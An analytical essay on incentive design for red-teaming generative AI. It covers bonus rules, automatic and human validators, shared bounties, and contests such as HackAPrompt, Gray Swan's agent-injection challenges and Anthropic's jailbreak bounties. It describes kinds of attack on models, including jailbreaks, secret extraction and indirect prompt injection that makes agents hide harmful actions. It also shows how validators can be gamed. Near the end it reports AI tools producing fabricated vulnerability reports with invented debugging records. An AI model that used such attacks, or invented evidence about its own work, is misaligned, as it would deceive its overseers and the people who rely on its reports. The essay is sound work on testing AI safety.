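If only validators' votes for stereotyping had earned points, a majority rule would have awarded 3 points and proportional scoring at most about 36. An organiser who pays by majority can still keep the individual votes, so the data can preserve the disagreement at first. But red teamers who learn that reports of stereotypes almost never pay will probably stop sending them, leaving validators with none to vote on.

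Proportional points help only if some validators can recognise the harm. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes how the organisers recruited participants in Africa for a second round because nobody there had taken part in the first. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have trained raters in every region and did not always know the context behind a submission. If a participant in Ghana reports an image that is offensive only locally, and none of the five validators knows why, the participant earns nothing for it under either rule.

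## Pay set by an automatic score: the ZEW experiments

Human validators are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. In 2025, three economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, Germany, ran two experiments in which software set the bonuses instead. It scored each of the model's replies immediately, so red teamers could see after every message how much they stood to earn. The experiments implemented part of an earlier proposal to run red teaming as a market.

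### A market with four roles

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them by trying to make them misbehave, but it leaves the details to later codes and standards. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024), Rehse, Valet and Walter proposed rules to fill this gap. They argue that a test should measure how difficult it is to make a model misbehave in a particular use, since nobody can rule out misbehaviour completely. One measure of that difficulty is how much an organiser has to spend to get a failure, with a higher amount indicating a safer model.

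Their market has four roles. The developer supplies the model and pays for the test, and an independent organiser recruits people and runs the platform. Red teamers look for failures. Validators check that each attempt falls within the agreed use, decide whether the output is unwanted, and rate its severity. Red teamers earn more for findings that are more harmful or more novel. The novelty reward is meant to coordinate a large crowd, because a finding loses value once someone else has reported a similar one.

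Rehse and colleagues want separate validators because paying red teamers for success is hard when they grade themselves, as Anthropic's did. They say every role needs its own incentives, but they do not explain how to pay validators. Without suitable incentives, validators could approve or reject submissions without reading them.

They compare the developer to a company paying for its own financial audit. According to ZEW's *AI Act*, a press release about the proposal, testing costs less when red teamers find fewer failures, so developers have a reason to fix problems beforehand. But a developer who pays for each accepted submission also saves money whenever a validator rejects one. So it matters who chooses the validators, and a developer who can choose between organisers may prefer one whose validators reject more submissions.

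### How the experiments set pay

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an unfinished draft by Rehse, Valet and Walter from September 2025, describes the two experiments but gives their size as 521 and 554 recruits in one place and "over 200 participants" in others. The figures here come from a later version, which gives a total of 1,075. Walter wrote it with the same co-authors as a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

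The researchers recruited US residents through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, in April and July 2025. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model chosen for its loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. Participants sent about nine messages per chat.

An OpenAI moderation program gave every reply a harassment score from 0 to 1. A second program calculated a novelty score by turning each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The novelty score was the distance from the new reply to the most similar earlier one by anyone in the same experimental group. Replies from the current chat did not count, so participants could develop an idea over several messages without lowering their score.

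This score measures how much a reply's content differs from that of earlier replies, which is not quite the same as whether it exposes a new flaw. If earlier replies were about politics, an insult about sport would look novel even if it exposed the same weakness. The score also tends to fall as earlier replies accumulate, so the same reply earns less if it comes later. This penalises duplicates, including accidental ones, and gives red teamers a reason to report findings promptly.

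In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or a novelty group. The control group saw only harassment scores and earned a bonus in proportion to the highest one in each chat. The novelty group saw both scores, and its bonus depended on the highest product of the two:

bonus = maximum bonus rate × harassment × novelty.

Novelty ran from 0 to 1 in April, so the novelty group could earn no more than the control group for the same harassment score, and usually earned less. If the novelty group did worse, lower pay might have been the reason. For July, the researchers rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2, so the novelty group always earned at least as much as the control group for the same score. Low pay would not easily explain a poor result in both experiments.

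The table shows what three replies would earn at an illustrative rate of £1 per chat, assuming the researchers rescaled novelty by adding 1.

| Reply | Harassment | Novelty (0 to 1) | Control | Novelty pay, April | Novelty pay, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh but fairly familiar | 0.6 | 0.4 | £0.60 | £0.24 | £0.84 |
| Milder but more novel | 0.4 | 0.7 | £0.40 | £0.28 | £0.68 |
| Harsh copy of an earlier reply | 0.6 | 0 | £0.60 | £0.00 | £0.60 |

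The rescaling raised pay and also changed which reply earned the most. In April, the milder and more novel reply earned the most, and a copy earned nothing. In July, the harsher reply earned the most, and a copy earned as much as it would have in the control group. Adding 1 to novelty made novelty a much smaller part of the bonus, so the July experiment tested higher pay and a weaker incentive to be original at the same time.

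### Novelty pay backfired

The novelty group achieved less novelty-weighted harassment (the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score) in both experiments, although the researchers had predicted it would achieve more. The averages below use the reply with the highest product in each chat. Novelty was apparently measured from 0 to 1 in both months.

| Measure | Control, April | Novelty pay, April | Control, July | Novelty pay, July |
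|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

Novelty-weighted harassment was 22% lower with novelty pay in April and 18% lower in July. Walter reports p-values of 0.025 and 0.037, which are the probabilities of a gap at least this large in the control group's favour if the pay rule made no difference. But the researchers had predicted the opposite, so a fairer test allows for a difference in either direction. That test gives p-values of 0.050 and 0.074, so the July result is weak on its own, though it helps that the difference was in the same direction in both experiments. The evidence that novelty pay reduced harassment itself is stronger, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

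Red teamers with novelty pay wrote more varied messages. The average distance of a message from the centre of its group's messages rose from 0.9212 to 0.9241 in April and from 0.9237 to 0.9252 in July. These differences are statistically clear but tiny, and the more varied messages did not make the model's replies noticeably more novel.

Low effort does not explain the result well. The novelty group sent slightly fewer messages per chat in April (8.5 against 9.3), but in July the numbers were almost equal and the gap in harassment remained. July's formula also paid the novelty group more than the control group for each increase in harassment. Walter attributes the result to participants struggling to pursue two goals at once. They could tell from the novelty score whether their last reply was unusual, but not where to look next.

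Walter recommends that organisers set a minimum harassment score before they reward novelty. Among replies with a harassment score of at least 0.5, average novelty was about 0.02 higher in the novelty group in both experiments. However, novelty pay affected which replies reached 0.5, so this comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. A minimum score sounds sensible because a novel but harmless reply is of no use to the organiser, but the rule would need to be tested in its own experiment.

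He also concludes that recruiting skilled red teamers matters more than bonus design, because participants with above-median bonuses produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment. Some of that overlap is automatic, since the bonuses came from the same scores, and with only three chats each, some participants were probably lucky. The experiments did not compare ways of recruiting.

### Did novelty pay save money?

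An organiser might accept weaker results if they cost much less. In April, the novelty group produced more novelty-weighted harassment per pound of bonus than the control group. In their 2025 draft, Rehse and colleagues treat this partly as a success for novelty pay, while Walter, in a later version, calls it an artefact of the payment formula.

The later version is right. In April, the novelty group's bonus was novelty-weighted harassment multiplied by a fixed rate of £1 per point, so each pound of bonus bought one point however well the group performed. Suppose a control participant and a novelty participant get identical replies, with a harassment score of 0.2 and a novelty score of 0.4. Both produce 0.08 points. The control participant earns 20p, so a pound buys 0.4 points, while the novelty participant earns 8p, so a pound buys one point. Under the July formula, the novelty participant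 would earn 28p, and a pound would buy only 0.29 points. The novelty participant would go from producing more points per pound than the control participant to producing fewer, with no change in behaviour. July's results did show lower efficiency for the novelty group.

The calculation also leaves out the fixed payment that everyone received. An organiser who cut only the bonuses would save a smaller share of the total bill, and might find it harder to recruit people again.

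Neither experiment had a group that received only fixed pay, so they do not show whether bonuses produce better red teaming than a flat fee. They also left out human validators, one of the four roles in the original proposal. The pay, the feedback and the main results all relied on the moderation program's scores.

### How often automatic validators are wrong

An automatic validator can mistakenly accept a failed attack, which wastes the organiser's money, or reject a successful one, which denies the red teamer pay they earned. Its false acceptance rate is the share of failed attacks that it accepts.

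Wan and colleagues compared eight validators, including OpenAI's moderation program. That program accepted 45 of the 992 replies that the human annotator considered failures, a false acceptance rate of 4.5%, and missed 35 of the 48 successes. Only 13 of the 58 replies it accepted were successes, so 78% of the bounties would have gone to failed attacks.

The program read each reply without the request that led to it, and it often wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A red teamer could therefore have earned money for a correct refusal. Most of the missed successes involved misinformation, for which the program has no category. It does have a category for harassment, so it may have worked better in the ZEW experiments, but Walter reports no human check of the scores.

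Other automatic validators use a language model with written instructions. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the one with the highest overall agreement with the annotator accepted 8 failures and missed 9 successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested a validator on attacks against recent models from several leading developers. The validator rarely accepted failures but missed almost a quarter of the successes, including a third of those in biology. The validator in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, mostly made the opposite error. It accepted 43 of 314 safe replies, apparently because it reacted to sensitive topics, and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones.

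*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, but this is the share of all 270 replies in its check that the validator wrongly called unsafe (10 replies). The study's other figures imply that only about 75 of the 270 were safe, so the false acceptance rate, the share of safe replies wrongly called unsafe, is roughly 13%. The false acceptance rate is what matters to someone deciding whether to send in a worthless submission.

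| Validator | Failed attacks accepted | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation program (Wan and colleagues) | 4.5% | 73% |
| Best of eight by agreement (Wan and colleagues) | 0.8% | 19% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 2.3% | 24% |
| *SARSteer* | 14% | 2% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |

These studies used different models, topics and definitions of harm, so the validators can't be ranked from the table. Validators with a low rate of one error often have a high rate of the other.

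Here too, false acceptances matter more when real successes are rare. With the error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard*, more than half of all bounties would go to failed attacks if fewer than about 3% of submissions were real successes. That would also distort the measure Rehse and colleagues proposed in 2024, because easily obtained false successes would make a safe model look easy to break.

Researchers have tried for years to build validators that are harder to fool. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, was a response to "empty jailbreaks", in which a model does not refuse but says nothing useful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) later had people check 6,642 outputs that a StrongREJECT validator had accepted as harmful. They considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The study prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

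The study then tested four other automatic validators on a selection of these outputs, half of them harmful, and they performed little better than chance. This test was harder than ordinary use because the StrongREJECT validator had already removed the obvious refusals. But it resembles the situation of an organiser who hopes that a second program will catch the first one's mistakes. Averaging several validators did not solve the problem, since they often made the same errors.

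### Why a 5% error rate rewards mass submission

Suppose an organiser pays $10 for each attack that an automatic validator accepts, and the validator accepts 75% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones. A careful red teamer makes six attempts an hour, and 30% of them succeed. On average, the validator accepts 1.35 successes and 0.21 failures an hour, so the red teamer earns $15.60 an hour.

Another red teamer sends a worthless message every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. The validator accepts nine of them, which earns the red teamer $90, almost six times what the careful one makes.

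Even with a validator whose false acceptance rate is 0.8%, like that of the best one in Wan and colleagues' comparison, the 180 worthless messages still earn $14.40, while the careful red teamer now earns $13.84. Human validators make mistakes too, but most would notice that all 180 submissions came from the same person. A program can judge them at once and won't flag the pattern unless someone designs it to look for patterns.

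Limiting the number of submissions is more effective. If each person can send only six an hour, worthless submissions earn just $3 an hour at the 5% error rate. But the limit has to cover every attempt the validator scores. Otherwise, red teamers who can see the score before they submit will make as many attempts as they like and send in only those that passed.

The ZEW experiments limited bonuses to one reply in each of three chats, which capped what anyone could gain from the program's errors. But participants saw a score for every reply, and only the best one counted. If a validator accepts each worthless reply with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one is 37% after nine replies (1 − 0.95⁹) and 95% after 59. Real errors are less random and therefore easier to exploit, because someone who notices that the program reacts to a certain harmless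 phrase can use it every time. Novelty pay would reduce the reward for repeating the phrase in nearly identical replies, at least under the April formula.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar effect in automated red teaming, where nobody was trying to cheat. One method tried each request up to 10,000 times, and the request counted as a success if the validator accepted any attempt. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false acceptances. They recommend collecting several accepted outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

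An organiser can also have people check the validator's decisions. Some researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) already do this, and one hired Mechanical Turk workers to test whether an automatic classifier was reliable enough. The study found no common standard for choosing the checkers.

Checking only the accepted submissions takes little work. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, a reviewer checking what OpenAI's moderation program accepted would have read 58 replies instead of 1,040, and would have caught all 45 false acceptances if they shared the annotator's judgement. But red teamers would have earned nothing for the 35 real successes that the program missed unless they could appeal to a person, as some prize competitions allow.

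## Prizes and shared bounties for breaking AI models

A contest or shared bounty fixes the prize money in advance, so a red teamer's pay depends on how many other people succeed. This caps the organiser's spending on prizes, however many submissions it accepts. It also gives red teamers reasons to hide findings from one another or to team up.

### OpenAI's shared bounty

*IH-Challenge*, a study OpenAI published in March 2026, tested whether extra training could stop users from overriding a developer's instructions. In the study, 127 remote workers in the United States attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version with the extra training, and that version with a monitor checking its replies. Each worker received ten combinations of a system and a type of task, such as getting the model to reveal a PIN it was told to keep secret. Every task in the dataset has a short program that checks the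 reply, which presumably left few borderline cases.

Workers earned base pay, and OpenAI added $30 to a combination's bounty for each worker assigned to it. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510. The researchers write only that it was "distributed among the people who succeeded", which probably means it was split equally. The table shows what each winner would receive under an equal split, and how that changes if a winner passes a working attack to another worker.

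| Winners | Each receives | Each receives after one more worker copies the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $510 | $255 |
| 3 | $170 | $127.50 |
| 10 | $51 | $46.36 |

According to the researchers, this design encourages workers to try hard on hard tasks and discourages them from sharing their work.

The first claim is true of each success. If all 17 workers have the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, a success is worth on average

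$30 × (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁷) / *p*.

Workers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against the retrained version and 7.1% against the version with a monitor. At those success rates, a success is worth about $83, $225 and $302, respectively.

But effort depends on how much an extra hour of work raises the chance of success. If an hour adds 20 percentage points on an easy task and 3 on a hard one, it is worth about $17 on the easy task (0.20 × $83) and $9 on the hard one (0.03 × $302). With a fixed bounty of $83, the hour on the hard task would be worth only $2.50, so splitting the pot reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. Hard tasks also pay a worker less on average, because sometimes nobody wins. The average bonus per worker would be about $30, $26 and $21 for the three systems.

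Workers made an average of 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini, 52 against the retrained version and 43 with the monitor. The researchers interpret the higher numbers as more effort. But people who succeed early have little reason to continue, so a harder target would draw more attempts under almost any pay rule. The study had no group with a different kind of bounty, so it can't separate the two explanations.

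### What a group that splits its winnings would do

The second claim holds for workers who act alone. Workers paid a fixed bounty for each success lose nothing by telling a friend how they did it, while a sole winner under OpenAI's rule loses $255. The deterrent is much weaker on easy tasks, where a tenth winner would lose less than $5.

A group that agrees to pool its winnings has the opposite incentive. Suppose five of the 17 workers have such an agreement, one of them finds a working attack, and three outsiders also succeed. If only that member uses the attack, there are four winners and the group collects $127.50. If all five use it, there are eight winners and the group collects $318.75. When *k* group members and *w* outsiders win, the group receives *k* / (*k* + *w*) of the pot, so it gains by sharing the attack among its members whenever anyone outside it has succeeded.

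The extra money comes from the three outsiders, whose shares fall from $127.50 to $63.75. The organiser pays $510 either way, but the success rate appears to be 8 in 17 (47%) instead of 4 in 17 (24%). If all 17 workers joined the group, one could do the work and each would collect $30.

Members of such a group would first have to find each other, which is not easy for remote workers who don't know who else has the same combination. One person with several accounts could do the same thing alone. The organiser could compare winning attacks and have near-identical ones split a single share, but a group could get round this by rewording its attacks.

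Public contests usually deal with the problem through rules. Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming contests on its Arena platform, bans multiple registrations and forbids participants from discussing successful attacks until it has awarded all the prizes. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, instead allowed teams of up to four. Allowing teams makes cooperation visible, and a team that shares a prize takes only one place in the ranking.

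### An exact criterion: HackAPrompt

The HackAPrompt competition drew more than 2,800 participants. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges, in which participants had to make a model output a set phrase exactly or reveal a hidden key. A program could check this, which left little room for dispute, and nobody had to produce anything harmful. The organisers also reran every submitted prompt on the chosen model, with its randomness turned down as far as possible, so a fabricated submission would have earned nothing.

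Participants submitted 41,596 prompts, and 83.2% of them worked. On the practice page, where people tried out ideas, only 7.7% of 560,161 prompts worked. Someone who saw only the submissions would have concluded that the models failed more than ten times as often as they did on the practice page.

The score for a successful prompt was 100,000 minus its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), with the result multiplied by its difficulty, from 1 to 10. Successes against ChatGPT counted double. Schulhoff and colleagues' worked example uses 10,000 instead of 100,000, which makes length matter about ten times as much. Cutting a prompt from 500 tokens to 100 raises the score by 0.4% under the formula and by 4.2% under the example. Either increase could decide a close ranking, and prompts got shorter towards the deadline.

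First place earned $5,000 in cash and $7,000 in sponsors' credits, and fifth place earned $500 in cash. A separate $2,000 prize went to the best entry against FLAN-T5, a smaller open model. Participants tried about 277,000 prompts on ChatGPT, 228,000 on FLAN-T5 and only 56,000 on GPT-3, although the organisers had expected most people to attack GPT-3, the default choice. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this pattern to the score bonus and the special prize. Prizes can evidently steer a crowd towards a target, though some participants also found FLAN-T5 easier to fool.

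Checking for an exact phrase is a poor way to detect many real harms. For example, an organiser can't test whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice by looking for a fixed string of words.

### Gray Swan's automatic judges and human appeals

Gray Swan's contests use more realistic criteria, which are harder to judge. In one contest in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or making purchases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes in 44 scenarios, each with its own written criteria. The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

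Most successes earned no money. Gray Swan's summary of the results lists 161 cash winners and prizes for overall performance, for the number of successes, for being first to break a given model in a given way, and for newcomers' first success. A prize for the first success discourages duplicates and waiting, while a prize for quantity rewards variations on an attack that already works. Offering both may have kept different kinds of participants interested, but the contest did not compare the effects of different prizes.

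An automatic judge assessed the attacks first, and participants could appeal its decisions to experts at the UK AI Security Institute. The organisers later turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, using a stricter automatic judge to filter out some that had counted in the contest.

A later contest, with a $40,000 prize pool, covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test of success for most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply concealed it. The reply had to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion. The organisers chose this cutoff from experience with earlier contests and did not tune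 it on the new data, so the contest doesn't show how many near misses a slightly lower cutoff would have accepted.

Participants in that contest made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judgement. Of those submissions, 8,648 (13%) succeeded, compared with 83% in HackAPrompt. HackAPrompt's participants could see whether the phrase had appeared, whereas Gray Swan's had to guess how the judge would score a reply. Gray Swan's participants probably also used the judge for feedback, since the contest's design encouraged quick trial and error.

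Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks with a hash, a short code computed from a text. Identical attacks on the same model and scenario have the same hash, but changing a single character produces a different one, so the method misses reworded copies.

Gray Swan has continued to use this format. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026 and a new three-week public bounty that several AI companies are sponsoring. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge with its largest prize pool so far.

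### Appeals correct only one kind of mistake

In Gray Swan's small 2025 contest at DEF CON, *Jailbreak LLMs while you attend DEF CON!*, participants got an immediate verdict from a program and could appeal if they thought it too harsh. Staff and invited experts reviewed the appeals after the event, and their decision was final. The rules also required the model to write most of the harmful content, so a participant could not supply the text in the prompt and have the model repeat it.

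People don't appeal when a judge wrongly accepts their work, so appeals correct only wrongful rejections. If a program receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them genuine, and accepts 80 of the genuine ones and 45 of the others, 36% of the accepted submissions are bad. If only the 20 people whose genuine submissions were rejected appeal, and all of them win, that share falls to 31%.

But if appeals are free, the people behind the other 855 rejected submissions also have a reason to appeal. If all 855 are appealed and the human reviewers wrongly accept 5%, another 43 bad submissions get through, and the share rises to 47%. In a contest with a fixed pot, those extra acceptances take money from people with genuine findings. An organiser could limit appeals per person and have the reviewers also check a sample of accepted submissions.

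The mobile industry association GSMA made the judges' decisions final in its red-teaming contest and refused to correspond about them, according to the rules in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. It broke ties in favour of the participant with the higher share of valid submissions, which gives people a small reason not to send in weak ones.

### Why noisy judging makes prizes expensive

Many contests pay by rank. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), first place earned $8,000, second place $3,500 and seventh place $250. For each challenge, another $200 went to whoever had the shortest successful prompt, and others could "steal" it by finding a shorter one. This bonus rewards people for refining known attacks, and perhaps for holding back their shortest prompt until just before the deadline.

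An advantage of ranking entrants over using a fixed cutoff is that the order doesn't change if the same validator is too strict with everyone. Random errors can still put a careless entrant ahead of a careful one.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works through a simple case with two people and one prize. Each person chooses an effort level *e*, which costs them *e*². The quality of their work equals their effort plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score equals that quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of *s*, and the higher score wins.

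If both people put in effort *x*, each has an even chance of winning. A little more effort raises one person's chance at a rate of 1 / (2√(π(*s*² + 1))) per unit, which gets smaller as judging gets noisier. That rate multiplied by the prize is the benefit of extra effort, and its cost is 2*x* per unit. Neither person wants to change their effort slightly when the two are equal, which gives

prize = 4*x*√(π(*s*² + 1)).

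The prize must also be at least 2*x*², the two people's combined costs, or they would do better not to compete. For an effort of 1, that minimum is only 2, so the formula determines the prize. The last column of the table shows how often someone who makes no effort would beat an opponent whose effort is 1.

| Judging noise (*s*) | Prize needed for effort 1 | Chance that an idle entrant wins |
|---|---|---|
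| 0 | 7.1 | 24% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 31% |
| 2 | 15.9 | 38% |

If an effort of 1 costs each person $20, the prize needed to get that effort rises from about $142 with perfect judging to $317 when *s* is 2. At that *s*, a $142 prize would produce an effort of only about 0.45. The prize has to be large even with perfect judging because luck also affects the quality of the work.

Spending more on judging can therefore save prize money. If better validators cut *s* from 2 to 1, the organiser in this example could lower the prize by about $117 without reducing participants' effort. Xu and colleagues use the same logic to compare ways of scoring workers.

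The example assumes that both people are equally able, which is unrealistic for a public contest. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the study's results. Even if the judging is accurate, a beginner who expects to lose to such people has little reason to try for the top prize, so it makes sense to offer some prizes that only newcomers can win.

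### Anthropic pays for a borderline success

Anthropic's contest in February 2025 produced an admittedly borderline result. The contest tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. In an earlier bounty, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one, with ten questions to try and rewards of up to $15,000.

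Anthropic at first offered no money for the new contest, a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days later, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards, and Anthropic's staff decided whether a method was universal.

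Four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, counting a two-person team as one participant. Anthropic judged that team's method universal. It called another participant's method "borderline-universal", because the participant had fed in parts of one answer and had to change the method substantially for some other questions. The other two methods did not meet the criterion for universality.

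Under the announced terms, the borderline participant would have received nothing, since someone else had already won the $10,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company chose to pay extra prizes to the two finishers who had won neither of the original ones. It paid $55,000 in all, so those two received $25,000 between them. This was generous to people who had done difficult work for an uncertain reward. But if future participants expect the same treatment, they have more reason to submit near misses.

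The automatic grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question. Most people ran it again. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all gradings would have come out differently with a corrected grader, and it regraded the work of two people who had got stuck on the last question. A wrong refusal could make someone lose a $10,000 prize for being first, even if a second try succeeds.

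### Current bounties at AI companies

Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty through HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes for companies. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets harmful answers to a set of biology questions. The payment increases with how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic applies an unpublished rubric and decides at its "sole criteria and discretion".

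OpenAI has given itself more discretion over rewards for partial success. Its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions with one prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several, so participants knew what the lesser achievement was worth. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize, for five questions, but replaced the second prize with smaller awards "for partial wins at our discretion". In July 2026, OpenAI raised the main reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, with partial awards still at its discretion.

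Discretion lets a company reward useful findings it did not foresee and makes the payment rule harder to game. It also leaves red teamers unsure whether they will be paid for a partial success, and the company that judges a finding also has to pay for it. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders cannot easily check whether similar findings earn similar rewards. Both also select participants by application, which may spare them some of the invalid reports that open software bounties attract.

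OpenAI has a separate public bounty that covers other safety problems and excludes jailbreaks. At launch in March 2026, its rules required attacks that hijack an agent to work at least 50% of the time. A numerical threshold is clearer than "reliably", but whether an attack meets it still depends on how many times the validator tries it. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten tries, but less than a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 50 of 100.

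Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks, along with prompt injections, though Google still encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. For security and abuse flaws, the base reward is up to $20,000, and bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise it to $30,000, according to the rules quoted in VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*. The quality bonus gives people a reason to write a clear report even when a rough one would be accepted.

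A graded scale could replace some of the yes-or-no decisions. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic proposed the scale for describing risks, not for setting pay. A method that is already public gets the highest score for being easy to find, so an organiser who used the scale to set pay would need a separate rule for novelty. Otherwise, people could earn more by copying a well-known jailbreak than by finding an equally powerful new one.

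## Software bug bounties and the flood of invalid reports

A software bug bounty pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). Writing a convincing report used to take hours and some knowledge of the code. A language model can now write one in about a minute, so people can try for a reward of hundreds or thousands of dollars with almost no effort.

The best record of what followed comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports the project receives.

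### How curl's bounty ended

curl started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne. It paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. Most reports were invalid even before AI tools became common. After six years, Stenberg counted 520 reports, of which 78 were vulnerabilities and 104 were real bugs that posed no security risk. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by AI.

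| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First six years, to spring 2025 | About seven a month | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026, after the bounty ended | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The 2025 figures come from Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), which put AI slop at about 20% of that year's submissions. At two reports a week, if 5% identify real vulnerabilities, that is only about three in half a year, so bad luck could explain part of the drop. But the share of reports that identified vulnerabilities was still below 5% in January 2026, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

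Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. For each report that identified a vulnerability, the team received 19 others, which took at least 28 person-hours to handle. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg tried several remedies before he gave up on the bounty. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming some in public helped a little.

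Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. The project concluded that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, according to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. It also left HackerOne but returned in March, still without paying for reports.

Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes how much better the reports were by April. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects reported the same trend in his informal poll. Better models invent fewer flaws, which would improve reports with or without a bounty, so the improvement can't simply be credited to the end of curl's bounty.

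The number of reports then became the main problem. The team stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 to rest. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived over one weekend and the following days, according to Stenberg's weekly update of October 24, 2026.

### Fabricated, mistaken and trivial reports

An invalid report can be fabricated, mistaken, or true but too trivial to count. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a fabricated report about a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen, with a made-up record of a debugging session. The sender may not have known it was fabricated. Stenberg thinks many people who send such reports sincerely want to help, so some may be passing on evidence invented by a model without checking it.

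Mistaken reports are about real code that the reporter has misunderstood. Trivial reports describe a real bug that could hardly hurt anyone, such as a failure that occurs only with settings that nobody would combine. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, but that AI tools and people still misjudge whether a bug is a vulnerability.

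A batch of reports from November 2026 shows how large this last problem can be. The curl project had signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

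The scanner had rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low. At curl's old prices, the scanner's ratings would have been worth about $24,500 and the team's own ratings $2,500. Nobody was earning a bounty, so severity can be exaggerated without a financial motive.

The team had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, partly to cope with the volume, so it might have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier. In a paid programme, raising the standard like this would cut people's earnings for the same work.

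Researchers who misjudge the severity of a flaw mostly overstate it. Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. This is partly because people who think a flaw is trivial often don't report it. He relied on this pattern when he decided that reporters should post low- and medium-severity problems in public, where more people can help assess them, and keep only the more serious ones private.

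### Google's freeze and Apple's cap

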